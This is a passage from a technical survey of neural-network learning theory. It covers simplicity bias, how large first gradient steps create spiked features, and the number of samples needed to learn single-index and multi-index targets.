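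Their solvable model shows where the difference comes from. In the lazy regime, a component's learning speed depends on how strongly the inputs vary along it, whereas with feature learning and small starting weights, it depends on how strongly the component correlates with the labels. If two components have input strengths 4 and 1 and label correlations 1 and 4, the lazy network learns the first about four times faster, and the feature-learning network learns the second about four times faster.

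According to *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025), *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2023) showed that a classifier's decision boundary depends first on the class means, then on the covariances, and only later on higher-order statistics. Linear learning is the first stage, since a linear classifier needs the classes to have different means. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) found that networks did well early in training on synthetic data that matched only the low-order statistics of the real data, but lost this ability later.

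Recent tests fit the same order:

- *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) splits images into Fourier amplitudes, which carry the correlations between pairs of pixels, and phases, which carry everything of higher order. Networks used the amplitudes first.
- *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) finds that an image-denoising network began to exploit correlations beyond pairs only after about 1,000 steps.
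- *Network Dynamics-Based Framework for Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared a tanh network with a linear one. Their accuracies separated at the same point in training at which replacing tanh by the identity in the trained network began to hurt.

The order in which networks learn statistics is better established than its cause. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first and that natural data contain more of the patterns that low-order statistics describe. One way to probe this is to remove the simple statistics, as *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) did by editing the data so that all classes had the same mean, or the same mean and covariance. Matching both sometimes backfired because it can add information about the class to higher-order statistics, which some networks learned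 to exploit after many epochs.

When the starting weights are small, "simple" need not mean linear. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, measure simplicity by the number of hidden units a function needs, so a single ReLU counts as simple although it is not linear. In their simulations, ReLU networks with small starting weights went through plateaus in the loss and added kinks from one plateau to the next. Their detailed analysis covers linear and quadratic networks and is partly heuristic.

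### When the preference for simple functions lasts

In the experiments of Hu and colleagues and Nakkiran and colleagues, the linear phase ends and the network goes on to learn more complex functions. The phase may not end if a simple feature already classifies every training example. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this with data in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. It reports that scrambling the complex features did not affect the trained networks' performance, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance. According to *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), networks favored a linear coordinate even when it separated the classes by a smaller margin than the complex one did. Such a network fails when the simple feature stops matching the label, for example when it identifies waterbirds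 by a water background and is shown one on land.

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, prove that gradient descent can give a two-layer ReLU network a lasting bias toward a straight boundary. In their example, one class forms a single Gaussian cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above and one below the horizontal axis. The best boundary is bent, but gradient descent turns every neuron toward the horizontal axis, which gives a straight one. A simplified version of Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. It turns neurons in three directions and produces a bent boundary with a lower test error.

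These proofs assume two input dimensions, unlimited data, a fixed second layer and a loss that is linear in the output. With that loss, the gradient with respect to the network's output stays the same size for every example however well the network fits it, whereas under the squared loss it shrinks as the fit improves. Vasudeva and colleagues find that the two optimisers still differ in experiments without these assumptions, and Adam did better than stochastic gradient descent on six image and text benchmarks with misleading features. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) also traces the order of learning to the optimiser. In two-layer linear networks with small starting weights, gradient descent learns the components of the target one by one, starting with the strongest. An idealised version of the optimiser Muon learns them all at the same time and finishes learning the weakest first.

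One reply to the objection is that simple features are often the right choice for the amount of data available. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, where the total length is that of the rule plus the corrections for its errors. Suppose a shortcut gets 90% of labels right and a complex rule gets 99%. The corrections then take about 0.47 bits per label for the shortcut and 0.08 for the complex rule. If the complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it gives a shorter total after about 2,600 examples. In the paper's experiments, networks moved from shortcuts to complex features along the path that this kind of calculation predicts.

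The reply does not apply to data in which the shortcut is always right, because the complex rule has no advantage on such data, however many examples there are. More data helps only if some of it contradicts the shortcut. Vasudeva and colleagues note that a bias toward simple functions can help when the test data resemble the training data.

### Targets without a linear part

The theorem of Hu and colleagues allows any bounded labels, so it also applies when the target has no linear part, as with the sign of |u·x| − 0.67 for Gaussian inputs. The linear model can then fit only chance correlations, which explain about d/n of the label variance. The network's output stays close to a constant for all (d log d)/η steps, and its test loss is nearly flat. The time to escape such a plateau depends on the target, and *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* conjectured in 2023 that it grows as a power of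 d, at least d².

The weights can be changing even when the loss is flat. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) finds that in two-layer linear networks, where the target does have a linear part, the weights can turn toward the informative directions before the loss visibly falls. Directly measuring the overlap between the weights and u distinguishes a network that is still aligning from one that has made no progress.

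## How a larger first step fits curves along the learned direction

A network can get past the linear stage after one gradient step on the first layer if that step is large enough, because refitting the second layer can then produce a curve. The procedure is the same as in the small-step case, where the fit stayed linear: one gradient step on the first layer, then ridge regression on the second with new data. The only change is that the step size η now grows with the size of the problem.

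In 2022, Ba and colleagues analysed step sizes of order 1 and of order √N and asked whether a sharp transition lies between them. In 2023, Moniri and colleagues found a series of transitions for step sizes η of order n^α, with α between 0 and 1/2.

### Which powers appear at which step size

With a small step, only the first-order term in the shift δ_i = η c_1 a_i (β·x) affected the refitted network. With a larger step, the higher-order terms matter too. The average of the k-th derivative of σ over Gaussian inputs is k!·c_k, which cancels the factorial in the expansion, so the k-th term is approximately

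c_k (η c_1 a_i)^k (β·x)^k,

a power of β·x multiplied by a coefficient that differs from neuron to neuron.

The refitted second layer can use this power only if the term stands out in the feature matrix, which has a row for each sample and a column for each neuron. The largest singular value of the k-th term is, up to constants, the product of three factors:

- the length of the vector of (β·x_j)^k over the n samples, about √n;
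- η^k, which is n^(kα);
- the length of the vector of a_i^k over the N neurons. Each a_i is about 1/√N, so this is about N^(−(k−1)/2).

Since N is proportional to n, the product is √n · n^(kα − (k−1)/2). The largest singular value of the untrained feature matrix is about √n, so the k-th term exceeds it when α is above (k−1)/(2k). This threshold is 1/4 for the square and 1/3 for the cube. The table ignores constants.

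| Powers of β·x in the features | Range of α | η for n = 1,000 | η for n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1/4 | 1 to 5.6 | 1 to 32 |
| 1, 2 | 1/4 to 1/3 | 5.6 to 10 | 32 to 100 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 to 3/8 | 10 to 13 | 100 to 178 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3/8 to 2/5 | 13 to 16 | 178 to 251 |

Moniri and colleagues prove that for α strictly between (ℓ−1)/(2ℓ) and ℓ/(2ℓ+2), the trained feature matrix equals the untrained one plus the first ℓ of these terms, up to a negligible remainder. It then has ℓ spikes, and the corresponding singular vectors span the same space as the first ℓ powers of β·x on the samples. The weight matrix still has only one spike, along β. The further spikes come from the activation, which bends the same push in different ways. (A second gradient step can add more spikes to the weights themselves, as Moniri and Hassani showed in 2026.)

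The threshold for the square also follows from the noise in the second layer. To output one unit of (β·x)², the second layer needs coefficients proportional to a_i², and the vector of these coefficients has length about √N/η². These coefficients also multiply the untrained nonlinear parts of the neurons, which behave like independent noise. With N = 10,000, this noise has a size of about 25 for η = 2 and 0.25 for η = 20. It equals the one unit of signal at η = N^(1/4), which is 10 here.

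A power is missing if the activation's Hermite coefficient of that degree is zero. For tanh, c_2 = 0, so the square is missing and the first nonlinear spike is the cube, at α = 1/3. For the ReLU, c_3 = 0, so the cube is missing instead.

Moniri and colleagues simulated a shifted ReLU network with d = 300, N = 500 and n = 1,000. The target was H_1(u·x) + H_2(u·x), with noise of variance 0.5. They used a step size of n^0.29, or about 7.4, which is in the range where two powers of β·x should appear. Two singular values separated from the bulk, and their singular vectors lined up with β·x and (β·x)².

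### What the second spike does to the error

The spikes matter for prediction because ridge regression hardly shrinks them. Moniri and colleagues prove that replacing the trained features with the untrained ones plus ℓ spikes does not change the limiting training loss, or the limiting test error if that error converges. Gaussian equivalence then applies to the untrained part alone, which gives formulas for the improvement over random features.

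For α below 1/4, the network still does not learn the nonlinear part of the target, so the linear floor that Ba and colleagues proved for steps of order 1 also holds for larger steps that grow more slowly than n^(1/4). When α passes 1/4, the test error drops further, by an amount that depends on the target's quadratic coefficient c*_2. Between thresholds, the limiting error does not depend on α or on the constant in front of n^α, so a plot of error against α is a staircase.

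The conditions are similar to those for small steps, including separate data for each layer and a link function of bounded slope, except that the activation no longer has to be odd.

To isolate the quadratic gain, Moniri and colleagues compared two targets at the same network size as before. One was H_1(u·x) with label noise of variance 1. The other replaced the noise with H_2(u·x)/√2, which also has variance 1. Because the linear part and the total label variance are the same, β is equally accurate for both targets, and its overlap with u is about 0.79. Training and test errors fell for both targets as log η/log n rose from 0 to 1/4. Between 1/4 and 1/3, the errors on the target with the quadratic term became lower than those on the noisy target.

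The measured errors fell gradually at step-size exponents below 1/4, where the limiting curve is flat. Moniri and colleagues note that convergence to the limit can be slow, and at n = 1,000 the step sizes in the two-power range differ by at most a factor of 1.8. A quadratic link also has unbounded slope, so these simulations don't quite meet the theorem's conditions.

### Why a curve needs a linear part

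The formula for the additional drop in test error at α = 1/4 is

Γ_2 · c*_1⁴ c*_2² / [c*_1² + (d/n)(c*² + noise variance)]²,

where c*² is the total variance of the target and Γ_2 does not depend on the target. The gain is zero if c*_2 = 0, since there is then no quadratic part to fit. It is also zero if c*_1 = 0, however large c*_2 is.

The factor c*_1⁴ reflects how well the learned direction β matches u. Divided by the square bracket, it equals m⁴, where m is the overlap between β and u. For Gaussian inputs, the quadratic Hermite polynomials of the two projections have correlation m², so a quadratic function of β·x can explain at most a fraction m⁴ of the variance of H_2(u·x). The corresponding fraction for the linear part is m², so a mediocre estimate of u hurts the quadratic fit more than the linear fit.

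The table gives the consequences for a noiseless ReLU target with its average removed. The last column is the lowest error that a quadratic function of β·x plus a linear function of x can reach.

| Samples in the gradient step | Overlap m | Share of the quadratic part within reach, m⁴ | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| d/4 | 0.39 | 2% | 0.089 |
| d | 0.65 | 18% | 0.077 |
| 4d | 0.86 | 56% | 0.047 |
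| 16d | 0.96 | 85% | 0.023 |
| No limit | 1 | 100% | 0.011 |

Without the large step, the floor is 0.091 in every row. With d/4 samples, a large step barely improves on it, although β already has an overlap with u that does not vanish as d grows.

The V-shaped target |u·x|/2 − 0.399, the nonlinear part of the ReLU, has the same quadratic coefficient as the full ReLU. But one step of any of these sizes leaves the limiting error on the V unchanged, because β points in a random direction and the second layer can fit curves only along β. Adding the linear part back makes the bend learnable, because the network learns a direction from the linear part and then fits a curve along it.

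### Steps of order √N

As α approaches 1/2, the thresholds get closer together and the number of spikes grows without limit. At η of order √N, the shift δ_i no longer shrinks as the network widens, so every power of β·x contributes at the same order. Studying the whole function is then more useful than tracking each power separately.

Take all the neurons with about the same starting coefficient a_i. They receive the same push, and their random projections w_i·x vary like independent Gaussian variables. If t is the input's projection onto the normalised β, their average output is

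h_κ(t) = E[σ(κt + z)],

where z is standard Gaussian and κ is proportional to η a_i. This is the activation, stretched by κ and smoothed by the random weights. Different values of a_i give different stretches, so the second layer has a supply of one-dimensional curves to combine.

Ba and colleagues used this in 2022 to construct a good second layer. They pick the κ for which h_κ comes closest to the link function g and call the remaining mean squared gap τ*. The second layer then gives weight only to neurons whose a_i produces this κ. Since the a_i are Gaussian, such neurons exist for every η of order √N, and τ* doesn't depend on the exact step size. Their theorem bounds the test error after ridge regression by

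10τ* + C(√τ* · √(d/n) + d/n)

for some constant C, a suitably chosen ridge penalty and n above a constant multiple of d. In addition to the earlier conditions on the target and the activation, the activation must be bounded, which excludes the ReLU.

The simplest case uses the S-shaped function erf as both activation and link. The average of erf(κt + z) over z is erf(κt/√3), so κ = √3 reproduces the target exactly and τ* = 0. The error is then of order d/n, so it can be made arbitrarily small by taking n to be a large enough multiple of d. A linear predictor's error on this target is at least 0.040. In simulations with d = 1,024 and N = 2d, Ba and colleagues increased η from 1 to √N. With small steps the error stayed above the linear predictor's minimum. With the largest steps it fell below that minimum and decreased roughly in proportion to d/n.

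With tanh as both activation and link, τ* is positive but small enough that the error bound is below the error of every linear predictor. Both examples are easy tests because the network only had to learn a small nonlinear remainder. About 91% of the variance of erf and 93% of that of tanh is linear.

For other pairs the bound may be uninformative, since 10τ* can exceed the variance of the nonlinear part. For some pairs, no step size can take the error below the linear floor. For example, a tanh network without bias terms computes an odd function of x whatever its weights are, while the nonlinear part of a ReLU target is even, so the network's error cannot fall below 0.091. Ba and colleagues expect that learning a good representation generally takes more than one step, even for a single-index target.

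### Exact error curves from a spiked model

In *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024), Cui and colleagues calculated the error at, say, n = 2d, which an upper bound with an unspecified constant does not give. They replaced the trained network with a spiked random features model, whose weight matrix is the sum of a random part and one rank-one term. Their step size η of order d corresponds to Ba and colleagues' step size of order √N.

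Three numbers describe the model: the strength r of the spike, its overlap with u, and the squared length of each neuron's random part. The cosine formula for β gives the overlap. The squared length grows because the part of the gradient that the rank-one approximation omits is no longer negligible at this step size. For an erf network and an erf target with n = N = d and η = d, the formulas give r = 0.61, an overlap of 0.69, and a squared length of 1.07, up from 1.

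The calculation extends Gaussian equivalence to weights with a spike. The replacement for each feature is now

σ(w_i·x + rt) → μ_0(t) + μ_1(t)(w_i·x) + μ_2(t)·g_i,

where t is the projection of the input onto the spike. The constants c_0, c_1 and s of the untrained case have become functions of t. The features are nonlinear along the spike, and for any fixed t they are linear in the other directions.

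Cui and colleagues start all second-layer weights at the same value, so every neuron has the same μ_0. Even with unlimited samples in the gradient step, the network can fit only combinations of the two functions μ_0(t) and t·μ_1(t) along u. When the activation and target are both erf and r = √3, μ_0 equals the target, provided the random part keeps length 1. For most other pairs of activation and target, some error remains.

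Their simulations used d = 2,000. In one, a tanh network learned sin(u·x), whose best linear predictor has an error of 0.064. The error of random features stayed well above this, while the error of the trained networks fell below it and was lower the more samples the gradient step used. For a tanh target, the network's average output along u was a straight line without the gradient step and followed the target curve closely when the step used 2.5d samples. Even a spike of strength 0.2 reduced the error considerably compared with unspiked features. The predicted curves matched the simulated networks closely in all these cases.

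The derivation uses the non-rigorous replica method from statistical physics and treats the leftover part of the gradient as if it had no preferred directions. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024) tested this simplification in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*. If the number of samples n in the gradient step is proportional to d, the leftover part does have preferred directions, so the spiked model is an approximation. With at least d^(1+ε) samples, for any ε > 0, the approximation is accurate and the spike points along u itself. In that regime they proved the error formula for odd activations and second-layer weights initialized from finitely many values.

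The variety of those starting values also matters. With an erf activation, a single value gives one stretched S-curve. Two values give two S-curves with different stretches, and their difference can rise and fall. In simulations of a ReLU network with 2,048 neurons learning a tanh target, the test error dropped clearly as the number of starting values rose from one to two and four. The formula matched these simulations even though ReLU is not odd. Gaussian starting values, as in Ba and colleagues' network, give a continuous range of stretches, but the proof does not cover them.

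A step of this size also changes the bulk of the feature spectrum, which smaller steps leave unchanged. The bulk can widen and develop a longer tail, which Dandi, Pesce and colleagues informally attribute to the many polynomial spikes merging into it. Heavier tails had already appeared in earlier experiments on trained networks, often together with better predictions.

*Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds that one gradient step in a deep network without activations also produces a low-rank spike aligned with the target in every layer. Such a network can't fit a curve at any step size, so the spike can only help it estimate a linear function. The paper finds that the spike helps when the inputs have low-dimensional structure aligned with the target.

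### One large step and several directions

When a target depends on several directions, a large step with n proportional to d still finds only one of them, the direction of the linear part. Dandi and colleagues proved this in 2023. Their conditional version of Gaussian equivalence shows that if N is also proportional to d, the refitted network can fit any function of the projection t onto the learned direction, plus terms that are linear in the other directions with coefficients that depend on t, but nothing else in the target.

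This explains why a wide network with a refitted second layer can fit the target x_1 + x_1x_2 after one step, even though that step finds only the x_1 axis. For any fixed x_1, the product x_1x_2 is linear in x_2. For x_1 + x_2x_3, fixing x_1 leaves a product of two directions the step hasn't found, so the step doesn't help. In simulations by Dandi and colleagues, one large step gave a far lower error than random features for x_1 + x_1x_2 but no improvement for x_1 + x_2x_3.

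Width matters here as well as step size. If N stays fixed while d grows, the untrained directions contribute nothing, and the network can fit only functions of the learned projection. For the target x_1 + H_3(x_1)x_2 + H_2(x_1)H_2(x_3), whose three terms have variances 1, 6 and 4, one large step gives:

| Samples n | Width N | Part of the target fitted | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order d | Fixed | x_1 | 10 |
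| Order d | Order d | x_1 + H_3(x_1)x_2 | 4 |
| Order d² | Order d² | All three terms | 0 |

The last row relies on a conjecture that Dandi and colleagues proved only for n and N proportional to d. Even in that row, the weights have learned only the x_1 direction, and the network fits H_2(x_3) by the same kind of brute-force estimation that lets kernels fit quadratic functions with d² samples. A kernel needs about d⁴ samples to fit the whole target, which has degree four.

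For the neurons to turn toward several directions in one step, n must be of order d². The reason is a comparison of signal and noise in one neuron's gradient. For a single-index target and a neuron with overlap m with u, the expected gradient along u is proportional to

c_1c*_1 + 4c_2c*_2 m + 18c_3c*_3 m² + …

At the start, m is about 1/√d. With d = 100, the linear piece of the target gives a signal of order 1, the quadratic piece 0.1 and the cubic piece 0.01. The sampling noise has length √(d/n), which falls to these levels at n = 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000. In general, a piece of degree k becomes detectable when n is of order d^k.

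Only the linear piece pushes all neurons along the same line. For the target H_2(x_1) + H_2(x_2), the push on a neuron is proportional to its starting weights on x_1 and x_2, so a neuron that starts with more weight on x_1 moves further toward x_1. Dandi and colleagues call this specialisation. They plotted the gradients of 40 neurons for a target of this form, with d = 512 and n = d² (about 262,000 samples). The gradients spread over the plane of the two directions.

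Their theorems specify how many samples are needed when the target's lowest nonzero Hermite piece after the constant has degree ℓ. With fewer than d^(ℓ−δ) samples, for any δ > 0, the share of every neuron's weight vector that lies in the target's directions vanishes as d grows. With on the order of d^ℓ samples and a step size larger by a factor of d^((ℓ−1)/2), the share stays above zero, and the neurons span exactly the directions that appear in the degree-ℓ piece. The positive result for ℓ = 2 extends 2022 work by Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi.

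More data alone doesn't make the neurons specialise if the target has a linear part. With d² samples, the signal from the quadratic part rises to the level of the noise, but it is still smaller than the linear signal shared by all neurons by a factor of √d. A step large enough for the quadratic signal to matter therefore moves every neuron overwhelmingly along the linear direction. Dandi and colleagues avoid this by estimating the linear part from the data, subtracting it from the labels before the gradient step, and adding it back to the final predictions.

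One experiment used a ReLU network with input dimension d = 512 and width N = 1,024. The target was g(x_1) + g(x_2) with g = H_1 + H_2/2 + H_4/24, so the target's linear part points along the diagonal between the two axes. When the number of samples n was well above d, a large first step without preprocessing beat the best linear predictor, but its error did not improve further even at n ≈ d². With preprocessing, the error at n ≈ d² fell below that of a quadratic kernel. When n was of order d, however, preprocessing made the network worse, because it removes the linear part of the target, the only part that can be learned from so few samples. At narrower widths, even the preprocessed network did not beat the quadratic kernel.

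## Sample cost when the target has no linear part

A single gradient step needs about d^k samples to find the direction of a degree-k part of the target. Many small steps need fewer, because each step raises the overlap m between a neuron's weight vector and the hidden direction u, and a larger overlap gives the next step a stronger signal. The signal is strong from the start if the target has a linear part, but without one, most of the data may go into raising m from its random starting value of about 1/√d.

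Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, calculated how much data this takes for one-pass stochastic gradient descent, which uses each sample for one step and then discards it. They train a single neuron whose activation equals the link function g of the target, and they rescale its weight vector w to length 1 after every step. For Gaussian inputs, the expected squared loss then depends on w only through m:

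constant − 2 (1!·c*_1² m + 2!·c*_2² m² + 3!·c*_3² m³ + …).

When m is small, the first nonzero term dominates, and its degree is the information exponent k. A larger k makes the loss flatter around m = 0, where nearly all random starting points lie.

### How the overlap grows

Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, give a short heuristic version of the calculation. Let η multiply the gradient of one sample's loss. Ignoring constants, one step changes m in two ways:

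- The expected gradient raises m by η·m^(k−1), in proportion to the slope of the loss.
- The gradient of a single sample is mostly noise perpendicular to u, with a squared length of about d. This noise lengthens w, and rescaling w to length 1 then lowers m by η²·d·m/2.

If the step size η is too large, rescaling reduces the overlap m by more than the gradient step increases it. The best choice, η = m^(k−2)/d, gives a net gain of m^(2k−3)/(2d) per sample. The table lists how many samples it takes for these gains to raise m from 1/√d to order one.

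| k | Example of a link | Gain in m per sample | Samples needed | At d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z, ReLU | 1/(2dm) | d | 1,000 |
| 2 | z², \|z\| | m/(2d) | d ln d | 6,900 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | m³/(2d) | d² | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | H_4(z) | m⁵/(2d) | d³/2 | 500,000,000 |

For k = 3 and d = 1,000, the overlap m starts near 0.03, and the first samples each raise it by about one part in two million. The first doubling of m takes three quarters of all the samples.

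Ben Arous and colleagues proved these rates up to logarithms. For k = 1, one-pass descent recovers u if n grows faster than d, and the overlap stays near zero throughout if n is much smaller than d. For k = 2, the corresponding thresholds are d(log d)² and d log d. For k ≥ 3, they are d^(k−1)(log d)² and d^(k−1), but the second assumes a step size of at most about 1/√(nd). With steps up to order 1/d, their argument still rules out recovery below about d^(k/2) samples.

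Once the overlap reaches any fixed positive value, about d more samples bring it close to 1, whatever k is. In simulations with d = 3,000, the runs on z³ − 3z used 90 million samples, most of them to reach a sizeable overlap. When the same model started at an overlap of m = 0.5, 1.5 million samples were ample for both z² and z³ − 3z. The number of samples needed also depends on small details of the link function. The function z³ has exponent 1, because it equals H_3(z) + 3z, and subtracting 3z raises the exponent to 3.

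The sample cost depends on the neuron's activation as well as the target. If the activation differs from the link, the coefficient of m^k in the loss is proportional to c_k·c*_k, so only degrees that appear in both functions give a signal. A linear neuron trained on z² − 1 has a flat expected loss, so its weights wander at random. For a target with pieces of degree 2 and 4, a neuron whose activation lacks the degree-2 piece needs about d³ samples instead of about d. Ben Arous and colleagues also give an example where the degree-2 coefficients have the same sign but the degree-4 coefficients have opposite signs. In that example, m rises to 1/√2 and stays there.

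For odd k, the initial sign of the overlap m also matters. The theorem assumes m > 0, because a neuron that starts with m < 0 moves toward m = 0 and stalls. This matters less in a wide network, since a negative second-layer weight reverses the required sign and about half of the neurons start with the correct one.

### One cubic target

The target f*(x) = (u·x)³ − 3(u·x) has a best linear approximation of zero. Four sample counts apply to it, ignoring constants and logarithms.

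| Method | Samples | At d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel | d³ | 1,000,000,000 |
| One-pass descent | d² | 1,000,000 |
| One-pass descent on a smoothed loss | d^1.5 | 32,000 |
| Information limit | d | 1,000 |

The kernel figure is the threshold for degree-3 polynomials. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* extends this threshold to Gaussian inputs and to every method that fits a linear combination of fixed features. The information limit comes from the d unknown coordinates of u. Damian and colleagues put this limit at about d/ε samples for an error of ε.

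Smoothing the loss closes part of the gap between d² and d. The smoothed loss at w is the average of the ordinary loss over points at a fixed distance from w. Each point comes from moving w by λ in a random perpendicular direction and rescaling the result to length 1. Damian and colleagues run one-pass descent on this average.

For the cubic target, the ordinary expected loss falls in proportion to m³. If λ is large, a displaced point has an overlap of about (m + λs)/λ, where s is a random number of size 1/√d that is equally likely to be positive or negative. Cubing this and averaging over s removes the odd powers of s and leaves

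(m³ + 3mλ²/d)/λ³.

The second term is linear in m, so the smoothed loss has a slope even at m = 0, much as it would if the target had a linear part. This slope is only about 1/(λd), but averaging shrinks the noise more than the signal. As long as λ is at most d^(1/4), the squared length of a single-sample gradient drops from about d to about d/λ⁶. At the starting overlap, the ratio of squared signal to squared noise therefore rises from 1/d³ to λ⁴/d³.

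With λ = d^(1/4), the ratio becomes 1/d², and about d^1.5 samples raise the overlap m to d^(−1/4). Smoothing no longer helps above that value, but ordinary descent then needs only about d/m² samples, which is again d^1.5. At d = 1,000, smoothing raises the overlap from 0.03 to about 0.18.

For k ≥ 3, the theorem gives a sample count of about d^(k/2) + d/ε. The second term can be larger: for the cubic at d = 1,000 and an error of 0.01, it is 100,000, about three times the number needed to find the direction. In simulations with k = 3, 4 and 5 and d from 256 to 8,192, the number of samples needed to reach a squared overlap of 0.5 grew roughly like d^(k/2). The theorem requires Gaussian inputs, a known link and a starting overlap of at least order 1/√d.

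As λ grows without limit, smoothed descent on the cubic target turns into a simple estimate of u, the average of

y_i (‖x_i‖² − d − 2) x_i.

The plain average of y_i x_i is only noise here. Weighting each sample by its squared length helps, because inputs with a large projection onto u are slightly longer than average. This weighted average needs about d² samples to recover u on its own. With d^1.5 samples, its overlap with u is about d^(−1/4), which is enough for ordinary gradient descent to recover u from that starting point.

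Damian and colleagues conjecture that ordinary minibatch descent can also reach a sample cost of d^(k/2) with a well-tuned step size and batch size. The minibatch noise keeps moving the weights, so over time they follow a gradient averaged over nearby points.

### Why d^(k/2) is a barrier, and for which methods

The matching lower bound concerns correlational statistical query algorithms, or CSQ algorithms. Such an algorithm never uses individual samples. It chooses functions h and receives the average of y·h(x) for each, with an error of up to τ. Gradient descent on the squared loss fits this description if every step uses new data. To learn a single-index target with exponent k from q queries, the algorithm needs

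τ ≤ (log(qd)/d)^(k/4), up to a constant.

An average over n samples has an error of about 1/√n, which turns this into n ≥ d^(k/2), up to logarithms.

The bound holds because the candidate targets are nearly uncorrelated with each other. The functions H_k(u·x) and H_k(v·x) have correlation (u·v)^k, which is about 0.00003 for two random directions at d = 1,000 and k = 3. Exponentially many candidates have pairwise correlations this small, so one query can correlate noticeably with only a few of them. The last step, from τ to n, is a heuristic because the lower bound allows worst-case errors, whereas sampling errors are random.

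Algorithms that use the labels differently can do better. Damian and colleagues cite one by Chen and Meka that learns polynomials of a few directions, including this cubic, with about d samples. It examines the inputs with unusually large labels. For the cubic, these inputs have a large projection onto u, so they are spread out more along u than in other directions. Applying a function to the labels can thus lower the information exponent, and the generative exponent is the lowest value this can reach. The CSQ barrier also does not apply to gradient descent that reuses its samples.

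### Polynomials of a few directions

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, proved a sample bound for targets with several hidden directions and no usable linear part. The target is a polynomial of degree p that depends on r directions of a Gaussian input. Let H be the average Hessian, the d × d matrix of second derivatives of f* averaged over the inputs. If H has rank r, a two-layer ReLU network learns the target with about

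n = d²r + d·r^p

samples. The bound omits logarithms and a factor that grows as H gets close to losing rank. With d = 1,000, r = 2 and p = 5, it gives about two million samples, compared with 10¹⁵ for a kernel.

The rank condition requires the target to have some average curvature along every combination of its directions. For a single-index target, H = 2c*_2·uuᵀ, so the condition is c*_2 ≠ 0. The product x_1x_2 satisfies it. The cubic target z³ − 3z violates it because its second derivative, 6z, averages to zero. The target x_1² + H_3(x_2) also violates it, since H has no x_2 component. For polynomials that violate the condition, the same paper proves a CSQ lower bound of about d^(p/2) samples.

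Training has three stages. The first subtracts the average label and the estimated linear part of the target from the labels. The second takes one gradient step on the first layer, with weight decay set so that the step erases the random starting weights and leaves only the gradient. The third redraws the biases at random, then fits the second layer by gradient descent with weight decay.

The gradient step works because the expected gradient for neuron j is approximately proportional to a_j·H·w_j. The matrix H maps every random vector w_j into the space of hidden directions, so after the step the neurons are random features of r variables instead of d. Distinguishing this gradient from sampling noise takes about d² samples, as with any degree-2 signal in a single step. The second layer then needs about r^p samples to fit a degree-p polynomial in r variables. The extra factor d in the bound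 comes from using the same data for both layers. With new data for the second layer, the bound is d²r + r^p.

A small simulation with d = 10 compared this procedure with random features and the neural tangent kernel on a target whose variance was split equally between degrees 2 and 4. The trained network reached almost zero excess error even with 100 neurons. Both lazy models fitted only the degree-2 part.

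The learned first layer also helps with new targets along the same directions. Learning the cubic H_3(u·x) from scratch takes many samples. But after training on about d² samples of a target with a quadratic part along u, the network has already learned the direction u. It can then learn the cubic by refitting only its second layer, with a number of new samples that does not grow with d.

The d² in the bound comes from finding the directions in one step. For a single-index target with exponent 2, one-pass descent needs about d log d samples. But a single step is easier to run in parallel because it averages independent terms. Dandi and colleagues estimate that it takes time of about d + log n with enough machines, whereas smoothed one-pass descent needs d^(k/2) sequential steps for a target with exponent k.

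### Targets learned in stages

A hidden direction with no linear signal of its own can become easy to find after the network has learned another one. Consider x_1 + x_1x_2. The signal that moves a neuron's weight on x_2 comes from the second term. With Gaussian inputs and a small weight on x_2, it is approximately proportional to

E[x_1 σ′(w·x)] = w_1·E[σ″(w·x)],

where w_1 is the neuron's weight on x_1. At the start w_1 is about 1/√d, so the signal is weak. The linear term x_1 soon raises w_1 to order one, and from then on x_2 receives a signal as strong as if the target contained x_2 by itself.

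For x_1 + x_2x_3x_4, learning x_1 does not strengthen the signal for x_2, because that signal is proportional to w_3·w_4, and neither weight depends on x_1 being learned. The product is about 1/d at the start, so training fits the linear term and then stalls.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, turned this into a condition for inputs whose coordinates are +1 or −1. A target has the merged-staircase property if its products can be ordered so that each adds at most one new coordinate. For example, x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 has the property, but x_1x_2x_3 alone does not. They proved that, in the mean-field regime, a fixed target is learnable with a number of samples proportional to d only if it has the property. The property is also sufficient for almost all coefficients, but some symmetric targets that have it still fail.

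*SGD Learning on Neural Networks* replaces the yes-or-no condition with a number, the leap. The target is written as a sum of products of Hermite polynomials in single coordinates. As the products are added one at a time, each is assigned the total degree of its factors in coordinates that have not appeared before. The leap is the largest assigned number, minimized over the order of the products. For example, H_2(x_1) + H_2(x_2) + H_2(x_3) + H_3(x_1)H_8(x_3) has degree 11 but leap 2, because the last product adds no new coordinates. For a single-index target, the leap equals the information exponent.

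The paper conjectures that one-pass descent takes d^max(leap − 1, 1) steps, up to logarithms.

| Target | Leap | One-pass descent | Fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 | 1 | d | d³ |
| x_1 + x_2x_3 | 2 | d, up to logarithms | d² |
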